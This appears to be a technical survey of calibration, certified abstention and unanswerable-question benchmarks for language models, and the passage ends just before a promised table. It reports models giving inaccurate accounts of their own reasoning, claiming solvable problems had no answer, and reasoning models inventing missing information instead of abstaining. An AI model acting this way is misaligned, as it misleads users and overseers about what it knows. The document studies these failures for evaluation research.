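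Maps that depend on the input can reorder answers more freely. Cattelan and Silva subtract the average logit from each logit, divide the results by a measure of their overall size, and use the largest result as the confidence score. This is like giving each input its own temperature. They tested many methods on 84 image classifiers, and this one reduced a normalised version of the area under the risk–coverage curve by up to 62%, using at most one labelled image per class for tuning. One classifier that previously couldn't reach a 2% error rate did so while answering 55% of inputs, with no retraining.

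### The gap to a perfect selector

A perfect selector would rank every right answer above every wrong one. If a model has accuracy a, the selector makes no errors up to a coverage of a. At a higher coverage c, it has to include wrong answers, and the accuracy of the answers it keeps is a/c. For a model that is right on 66% of questions, this gives 100% accuracy at 60% coverage and 82.5% at 80% coverage.

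Rabanser and Papernot define the *selective classification gap* as the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual one. At 60% coverage, the gap is 30 percentage points for the first of the two models above and 10 for the second. They prove that, with high probability, the measured gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

gap(c) ≤ ε(Bayes) + ε(approximation) + ε(ranking) + ε(statistical) + ε(other)

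- *Bayes noise* comes from inputs whose correct label is inherently unpredictable, for example because the people who label them disagree.
- *Approximation error* arises when the model is too limited to make the best prediction that the input allows.
- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by selecting the wrong answers. It equals the average chance of being right in the best possible selection of the same size, minus the average in the actual selection.
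- *Statistical noise* reflects the size of the test set and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The remaining slack comes mainly from imperfect training and from differences between the training data and later inputs.

Calibration can matter here only through the ranking error, and a strictly increasing map leaves that term as it was. (Rabanser and Papernot add that such a map reduces the approximation error. By their own definition, however, this term depends on the model's predictions and on the selected set, and the map changes neither.)

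Ranking error is related to grouping loss, because a better selector would separate questions that have the same score but different chances of a right answer. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a proof that a model is multicalibrated exactly when no other predictor can forecast its errors better than its own scores do. As a practical test, they suggest training a second model to predict the first one's errors; if it does so better than the first model's scores, the ranking can be improved.

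In their main experiments, averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap more than temperature scaling did. In a smaller test of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model, on two multiple-choice exams, temperature scaling lowered the ECE without narrowing the gap, while averaging five fine-tuned copies improved both. Question difficulty had a much larger effect. On MMLU, the area of the gap was 0.107 overall, 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. Using a model three times the size reduced the overall area to 0.082.

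### What calibration adds to a threshold

When scores are calibrated, the threshold t limits the error rate. The accuracy of the selected answers equals their average score, which is at least t, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate at or below 20%. The operator can estimate the selective risk of any other threshold without labelling more answers, by subtracting the average of the scores above it from 1. If errors become more or less harmful, Chow's rule gives the new threshold. With raw scores, the operator would have to go back to labelled data each time.

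Labelled data can be used to decide when a model should abstain, even without calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice data sets, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but for the ten most accurate, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, data set and prompt.

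| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain on an exam with a penalty of 1 or 2 points per wrong answer. They chose each threshold using just 20 labelled questions, and the models scored substantially higher than models that always answered.

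Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), while the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically significant. Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will be better at ranking their answers but not better calibrated. The evidence about calibration is weak, because with 14 models a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36. More accurate models could well tend to be better calibrated. The models tested are also several generations old.

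### Certifying a threshold

A threshold chosen from a small sample may do worse on new questions. Suppose a system answers 100 labelled questions on which its confidence is above some threshold, and gets 8 wrong. The true error rate could be 6% or 12%. If the engineer tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best, its true error rate is probably higher than the measured one.

The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a suitable upper bound in 1934. For k errors among n answers, it is the error rate U at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

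Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

With δ = 0.05, the procedure gives a bound above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. For 8 errors in 100 answers, the bound is 14.0%. If there are no errors, the formula reduces to U = 1 − δ^(1/n), so certifying a 10% error limit takes at least 29 answers and a 1% limit takes at least 299.

The engineer then looks for the lowest confidence threshold whose bound is within the limit. Each of the K thresholds is another chance for a bound to come out too low, so Shen corrects for the search by replacing δ with δ/K. With 20 thresholds, the bound for 8 errors in 100 answers rises from 14.0% to 18.6%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes the same correction for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, and returns no threshold if none meets the limit.

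*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) checks thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need to divide δ among them. But the engineer has to start at a threshold that selects a fair number of answers, because a single right answer only gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate.

Certified thresholds for neural networks go back at least to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which finds one by binary search. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the Clopper–Pearson version to question answering with language models. The guarantees from all these methods are valid with any score, but a better score lets the system answer more questions under the same limit.

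### Conformal abstention

*Conformal prediction* is another way to get guarantees from held-out data. It assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. The new question's uncertainty score is then equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. If a system with 999 calibration questions answers whenever the new score is no higher than the 500th lowest calibration score, it will answer a new question with probability 500/1,000, barring ties.

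Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used this approach to limit how often a language model gives a wrong answer. Their method abstained much less than methods using token-probability thresholds on a data set with long responses, and performed about as well as them on short trivia answers.

Their limit applies to the probability, over all questions, that the system answers *and* is wrong. This is easier to meet than a limit on selective risk. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of them wrong has a joint error rate of only 10%, but a selective risk of 50%. Similarly, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, limit the average rate of false responses and count every abstention as factual. A system that never answers would satisfy such a limit,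 so coverage has to be reported with it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim for a guarantee on the answered questions alone. They use Bayes' rule:

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered)

Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 calibration questions, and the threshold selects 500 answers, 420 of them right. Apart from small corrections, Xu and colleagues' bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.84, which is just the observed accuracy of the selected answers (420 out of 500). The bound has no margin for sampling error because it treats the calibration accuracy of 60% as the true accuracy. A Clopper–Pearson bound includes that margin and would guarantee an accuracy of only about 81% here.

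Selective risk is difficult to control directly because raising the threshold doesn't always lower it: a stricter threshold may remove a right answer and leave the wrong ones. Standard conformal risk control assumes a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore settle for a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a target of 15%, the error rate averaged 14.3% on a set of conversational questions and 13.8% on medical exam questions. The system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions respectively, 6 to 7 percentage points more than a method based on a cautious finite-sample bound.

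These guarantees all assume that later questions resemble the calibration questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tries to relax this assumption for questions that arrive one after another and may come from an adversary. The certificates also cover a single error rate across all answered questions, though an operator could set separate limits for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions.

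### Eleven small models under a risk limit

Shen's study examines calibration, ranking and certification together. It covers eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each question, they gave a letter and a confidence between 0 and 100. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA.

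Shen first had to fix a defect in the TruthfulQA data. The correct answer was always option A, so a model that always chose A would have had a perfect score. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

The models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and task, whatever the model's size. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy came closer to this constant confidence, not because they expressed more doubt. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to as little as 0.02, and to no more than 0.12 in any of the 22 combinations. (Shen writes that it improved every one, but the results show an exception. For Qwen2.5-14B on the science questions, the ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033.)

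The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. Token probabilities may be more informative. Using them, Llama 3 8B had an average AUROC of 0.71 in Plaut and colleagues' tests, which included both of these data sets. The similar Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 on the two data sets with stated confidence.

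Shen then looked for thresholds with a certified selective risk of at most 20%, at 95% confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations had one:

| Model and task | Error rate, all questions | Certified coverage | Error rate, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

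On the science questions, the two models passed mainly because they were accurate, and abstention contributed little. Abstention made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where the system had to decline more than half of the questions. Gemma 3 12B received no certificate on the science questions, although it was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. Both models were probably so close to the limit that the outcome depended on which 200 questions were used for calibration.

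No combination passed at a limit of 10%. For the best model, the small calibration set is enough to explain this. With an error rate of about 8%, the model would make about 16 errors in 200 questions on average. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 16 errors is about 12%, even before correcting for trying several thresholds. By a rough calculation, certifying this model at 10% with 20 candidate thresholds would take about 1,700 labelled questions.

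Shen also tested what happens when the new questions differ from the calibration questions. Five models answered TruthfulQA using thresholds chosen on the science questions for a 20% limit. Shen ran the test once with raw confidence and once after fitting a separate temperature for each task.

| Model | Raw: coverage / error rate | Temperature per task: coverage / error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% / 30.8% | 100% / 30.8% |
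| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% / 21.3% | 100% / 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% / 49.6% | 97.9% / 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% / 50.6% | 0% / none answered |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% / 32.6% | 34.8% / 20.9% |

With raw confidence, all five models exceeded the 20% error limit on TruthfulQA. Most had been accurate enough on the science questions to stay within the limit while answering nearly everything, so their thresholds were low. Their stated confidence was just as high on TruthfulQA, so nearly every answer cleared the threshold again.

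Recalibrating for each task brought Gemma 3 12B almost back to the limit, but the model then abstained on two thirds of the questions. Recalibration did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It also required labelled questions from the new task, which an engineer could instead use to choose a new threshold directly.

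## Kinds of unanswerable question and how models respond to them

Every question in Shen's study had a correct option, so a confidence threshold only had to separate right answers from wrong ones. Chatbot users, however, may ask questions that have no correct answer. To study how models handle these questions, researchers first have to define them, and their definitions differ.

### Where researchers draw the line

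Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three groups. A model may abstain because the *query* is ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know, because the *model* itself is likely to get the answer wrong, or because answering would conflict with *human values*, for example by being unsafe or invading someone's privacy.

Each of the three gets a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers completely if all are 1. Between those extremes, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. Suppose a question with a false premise scores 0.2 for answerability, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.95, and the ethical score is 1 because there is no objection to answering. The average is 0.72, so a system that answers above 0.7 would answer. A system that required each score to pass its own threshold would abstain. Most current methods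 use only the model's confidence, and Wen and colleagues doubt that confidence can capture whether a question is answerable.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classifies pieces of knowledge instead of questions. It distinguishes knowledge that a model produces however the question is phrased from knowledge that it produces only under some phrasings. It also covers two kinds that the model can't produce at all: what people know but the model lacks, and what nobody knows.

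The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. A better prompt can bring out knowledge the model shows only under some phrasings, and a web search can supply a fact the model lacks, but neither helps when nobody knows the answer.

But the scheme has no natural place for false premises. The question of when Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* has no answer, even though people know who wrote the book and that information may be in the model too. The survey also discusses ambiguous questions under the category of knowledge that no human has. That category doesn't fit the question about when "we" last missed the college tournament, because the asker could clear up the ambiguity with one word.

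*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls knowledge "unanswerable" for a given model if that model doesn't produce it under any phrasing of the question.

### How test-makers build unanswerable questions

*SQuAD 2.0*, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, tests whether a model can tell if a passage contains the answer. Crowd workers read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that it didn't answer, although it contained something that looked like an answer. For example, a paragraph might state that a treaty of 1763 gave Canada to Britain, and the question might ask which treaty gave Canada to Spain. The data set mixes more than 50,000 such questions with about 100,000 answerable ones. The label "unanswerable" means only that the paragraph lacks the answer.

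*SelfAware*, from Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), tests whether a model recognises questions that have no settled answer. They collected questions from sites such as Quora and kept 1,032 that all their reviewers considered unanswerable. Some concern matters on which scientists disagree, while others call for speculation, personal taste or philosophy. The 2,337 answerable questions came from existing quiz and reading data sets.

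Yu, Min and colleagues built *CREPE* from questions people asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the 8,400 questions, wrote them out and corrected them. The askers believed these presuppositions, so the mistakes are often subtler than assuming that Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*. They are also harder to label, because an annotator has to notice the assumption and know that it is false.

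An easier method is to ask about something invented, such as the population of a made-up village called Ostrembury. Nobody needs to research whether the question can be answered, because the village doesn't exist. However, a model may decline only because it doesn't recognise the name, and then it would also decline to answer about a real village that it had rarely seen in training. To check for this, a test needs obscure real names alongside the invented ones.

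The most serious weakness of these tests is that the wording of a question can reveal its label. In SelfAware, the unanswerable questions come from discussion sites and the answerable ones from quizzes. A program could learn to label questions about the meaning of life unanswerable and questions with names and dates answerable, without being able to judge whether an answer exists. SQuAD 2.0 has a similar problem, because adding "not" or "never" is an easy way to turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. CREPE has less of this problem because both kinds of question come from the same forum.

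Even careful pairing of answerable and unanswerable questions can leave a clue to which is which. For some of the maths and science questions in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues copied answerable problems and deleted everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells half of them. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The topic stays the same, but the unanswerable version is always shorter. Researchers can check for such clues by testing how well word counts predict the labels.

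### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues considered 82 data sets, chose 17 of them, including SQuAD 2.0, and made three more. Together, the 20 data sets contain more than 35,000 prompts in six categories. These are false premises, missing context, unclear intent, unknown answers, subjective questions and *stale* questions, whose answers have changed since the models were trained.

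The main measure is *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the researchers also measured *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

Recall was almost perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers but close to zero for some models on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every data set. Across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average recall.

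Models that were more accurate on answerable questions weren't reliably better at abstaining. Accuracy and abstention rose together on school maths problems with missing information, but on questions about recent events, models with higher accuracy abstained less often when the answer had changed. Models that are good at recalling facts may also be more likely to recall outdated ones.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt, reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), also includes the correct label for the question. When that label calls for abstention, the judge may be more likely to count a vague reply as one. The prompt should have omitted the label, which contains no information about what the model wrote.

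### What reasoning training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, and the decline extended to maths and science, the subjects on which reasoning training concentrates. When a problem lacked information needed to solve it, they often made that information up.

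Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its abstention. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on solvable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite answers.

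Their two comparisons are weak evidence for that explanation because both reasoning models were trained to imitate solutions from the same larger model, DeepSeek R1, rather than trained with rewards. The Tülu 3 family of models provides a better test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example conversations and on preferences improved abstention in most categories, although training on conversations made abstention much worse on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention.

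A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. The low scores therefore reflect the models' default behavior and not only the limits of their ability.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Running newer models on the same questions would require relabeling some of them, because a stale question becomes answerable for a model whose training data include the new answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses three smaller sets of 50 questions each, covering subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, and reports abstention rates from 0% to 44%. The judge also counted 8% to 14% of the models' replies to ordinary conversational openers as abstentions.

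### Questions that a model has no way to know

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence instead of abstention. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifty of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The others involved spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and looking up single words in well-known books.

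The kiosk did have a colour, which anyone walking past could have seen. In the knowledge-boundary survey's terms, this is knowledge that people have and the model lacks. If the model can only guess among four options, a confidence of 25% is sensible.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guesses at 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

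For the stronger models, the unknowable questions caused much of the miscalibration, and in a surprising direction. The models usually stated 25%, but they guessed right far more often than one time in four, so they were *underconfident*. A short calculation shows why this hurts their score. If a model always states 25% and is right with probability q, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − 0.25)² + (1 − q)(0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.5q

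The model's score is 0.1875 when q = 0.25 and rises to 0.3125 when q = 0.5. The score gets worse as the model guesses better because its stated confidence doesn't change. Flash-Lite was instead severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

The prompt may also have contributed to the 25% figure, since it told the models that 25 was the baseline for random guessing. A model could repeat that number whenever a question seemed to require a guess, without estimating its chance of choosing correctly from the options given. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that instructions and framing may affect stated confidence.

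Here, more reasoning did not obviously worsen GPT-5's Brier score, which was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. This doesn't contradict the AbstentionBench results, because a model that has to pick an option can express doubt only through its confidence percentage. ConfidenceBench scored every refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals on the word questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so they belong under "human values" in Wen and colleagues' scheme and are weak evidence of what the models knew.

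### How often current models decline to answer

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), contains factual questions from several fields and tests whether a model abstains when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Version 1.1 (October 2026) has 3,000 questions with free-form answers, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

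The test produces three numbers that are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so abstaining costs nothing. The *hallucination rate* leaves out the questions the model got right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

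On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, and the remaining 9% or so were partly correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered incorrectly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

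Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, although it is too small to hold much factual knowledge. A low rate means that a model seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the share of questions attempted for two slightly older models in September, on the previous version of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% and Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%, so they declined 6.6% and 12.2%. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of all questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, so it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. Its selective risk, the share of attempted questions it got wrong, was about 25%. Its predecessor, Fable 5, gave slightly fewer correct answers but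 also fewer wrong ones, and the two had the same net score.

Every question behind these figures has a correct answer, so the figures measure gaps in a model's knowledge, not its ability to recognise an unanswerable question. A model could do well by recognising obscure topics and still give a date for Orwell's *Tom Sawyer*, because neither Orwell nor the novel is obscure.

### When the prompt produces the abstention

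A model may answer "unknown" because of how the question is posed. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic problems from the FLD and FOLIO data sets. Each problem supplied some facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false, and each had a definite answer. The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

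| Model and data set | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | "Unknown" chosen | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
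| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered accuracy on the logic problems by an average of 19.8 percentage points, but made little difference on four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect on the logic problems. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

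Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option from the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% of these problems right. The researchers conclude that the abstention reflects a bias, since the models could answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Guessing between true and false gives 50% accuracy, so models that could solve about a third of these problems and guessed at the others would be expected to reach the observed 66%. Whether they should have answered depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one gains, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 67%, so at 66% accuracy the two were about equally good.

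The table also supports this. In all six rows, the models were more accurate on the problems they still answered than they had been on the full set, so they tended to choose "Unknown" where they were more likely to be wrong. They also chose it much more often on other problems from the same data sets whose conclusions couldn't be determined.

Adding the option also changes the task. A prompt that offers only "true" and "false" implies that the facts settle the question. With a third option, the model has to work out whether they do, which is harder when the proof is long. A random word may have worked as well as "Unknown" because the obvious use for a third option, in a logic problem that already offers "true" and "false", is "neither".

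However, part of the effect looks like an artefact. In about 41% of "Unknown" responses, the model had already reached the correct answer in its written reasoning. (The reasoning models in AbstentionBench made the opposite error, expressing doubt in their reasoning and then answering anyway.) Small Gemma 4 models trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than their pretrained versions, but this difference largely disappeared in the larger models. Ling and colleagues suggest that such training rewards "I don't know" both when a problem has no answer and when it is too hard for the model.

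The models' explanations of their own abstentions fit that suggestion. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they were unable to solve the problem or because it had no answer. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models replied that the problem had no answer, although every one of those problems had one.

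## Why a recalibrated answer score does not show whether a question can be answered

A recalibration map can lower a model's confidence, but even a good map may not make a system decline unanswerable questions. The map starts from the score of one answer, and many such scores only measure how that answer compares with other possible answers.

### Answer probabilities compare answers with one another

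Suppose a multiple-choice test asks in which year George Orwell finished *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and the options are 1937, 1939, 1941 and 1943. If the model's logits for the four years are 0, 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 1939 a probability of 0.81. The four probabilities have to add up to 1, so they can't all be low. The softmax treats every input as a member of one of the listed classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls a closed-world assumption.

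The softmax also discards information that might have helped show whether the question can be answered. If the network lowered all four logits by 10 because none of the years fitted, 1939 would still have a probability of 0.81, since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists of options. The models' mean confidence in the option they picked was still 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other data sets, one about choosing software tools and one about human rights cases.

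Agreement among samples has a similar weakness, since it is perfect even when every sample gives the same wrong year. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more generally that most methods of this kind measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct.

The closed-world assumption is strict only when the options are fixed. In free text, a model can reply "Orwell didn't write that book", which takes probability away from "1939". P(True) concerns one proposed answer at a time, so it could be close to 0 for every year. Researchers have to measure whether such scores fall when a question has no answer. If a score doesn't fall, recalibration can't correct it, because the score is the map's only information about the question.

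### One hundred questions with the same score

A model might answer 100 questions with a raw score of 0.9 on each answer. Eighty of the questions are answerable, and the model gets 72 of those right. The other 20 are unanswerable, so every answer to them is wrong. Overall accuracy is 72%, so a recalibration map fitted to these questions changes 0.9 to 0.72.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | Actual accuracy | Recalibrated score |
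|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Unanswerable | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The new score is perfectly calibrated on the 100 questions overall, but it is too low for the answerable ones, for which the raw score of 0.9 was exactly right, and far too high for the unanswerable ones.

Recalibration improves the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. If the system could distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, it could give the answerable ones a score of 0.9 and the others a score of 0, which would bring the Brier score to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072. The difference of 0.1296 is grouping loss, which recalibration based on the score alone cannot remove.

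No score threshold separates the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the system answers all 100 questions, including the 20 unanswerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes it abstain on all 100, including the 72 it would have answered correctly.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, answering everything gives a total penalty of 28 and abstaining on everything gives 20. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on everything is therefore the right choice given only the score. A system that could recognise the 20 unanswerable questions would abstain only on those, for a penalty of 4, and make 8 errors on the rest, for a total of 12.

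The calibrated score also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If their share is u and nothing else changes, the accuracy at this raw score is 0.9 × (1 − u). When u rises from 20% to 40%, accuracy falls to 0.54, but the map still gives every answer a score of 0.72. When u falls to zero, accuracy rises to 0.90 and the same score is too low. The model is equally good at answerable questions in all three cases.

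An operator may not notice such a change without labelling new questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a logistic map to one set of trivia questions and applies it to another data set without refitting. It acknowledges that the map has no finite-sample guarantee on the new data. The paper also cites earlier work in which a program that predicts errors did better when its training examples included some from outside the original domain.

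### Adding unanswerable questions to the calibration set

Including unanswerable questions when fitting the map corrects the average score. The example already does this, with 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. If the calibration set had contained only the 80 answerable questions, the map would have left 0.9 unchanged, and the system would have been overconfident on the full mixture.

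Recalibration with an increasing map doesn't correct the ranking, because the map keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose another 100 questions, all answerable, have a raw score of 0.6, and the model gets 60 right. The map leaves their score at 0.6, so the 20 unanswerable questions, at 0.72, still rank above those 60 right answers. A cutoff high enough to reject the unanswerable questions would also reject the 60 right answers.

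It is also hard to decide what to record when a model correctly declines to answer an unanswerable question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 if they had not given a factual answer. They did so after 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, depending on the model. When they did not follow the instruction, most models usually reported 1. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet usually reported figures such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. The study therefore excludes abstentions from its calibration error, because a confidence score must concern the same proposition as the outcome it predicts.

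A high token probability also does not show that a question can be answered. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), refusals had high token probabilities because they were fluent, assertive statements of ignorance. If an engineer marks these refusals as wrong when fitting the calibration, the fit penalises good behaviour. If the engineer marks them as right, the score measures whether a reply is appropriate instead of whether an answer is correct, and a confident refusal can then have the same score as a confident invented answer.

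### Adding a "cannot be answered" option

The Orwell question would be less misleading if the test had a fifth option, "none of the above". The probabilities would still add up to 1, but the model could assign most of the total to that option.

Adding the extra option changes the task, so the engineer has to run the model again with a different prompt instead of refitting the old scores. Both the answers and the raw scores may change. As Ling and colleagues found with "Unknown", a model can also choose the extra option on questions it could have answered.

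How well a "none of the above" option works depends on the other choices. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, the models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists of random wrong choices. They chose it for 79% to 88% of lists whose wrong choices came from the original HotpotQA question, and so were more plausible, but for only 7% to 37% of the lists of human rights cases.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU. Performance fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, regardless of model size. The drop was 14.6% in mathematical reasoning and 48.1% in business ethics. It may be smaller in maths because a model can check a calculation without looking at the options, while in business ethics it is easier to accept the option that sounds best.

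A question with a false presupposition is more like the ethics case, because it usually has a specific answer that looks plausible. The new option lets the model reject the question, but the model still has to detect that the presupposition is false.

### Supplying answerability as a second input

A map can also take two inputs, the confidence score and an estimate of whether the question is answerable. With a perfect estimate, the Brier score in the example falls to 0.072. This solves the problem, and the separate maps that Chen and colleagues fitted to different groups of questions work on the same principle. However, the estimate must contain information that the confidence score lacks.

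The next table shows how much a detector of a given quality would help with the 100 questions. The detector flags questions it classifies as unanswerable, and the map gives one score to flagged questions and another to unflagged questions, each equal to the accuracy in that group. The calculation assumes that, among answerable questions, the flags are unrelated to whether the model's answer is right.

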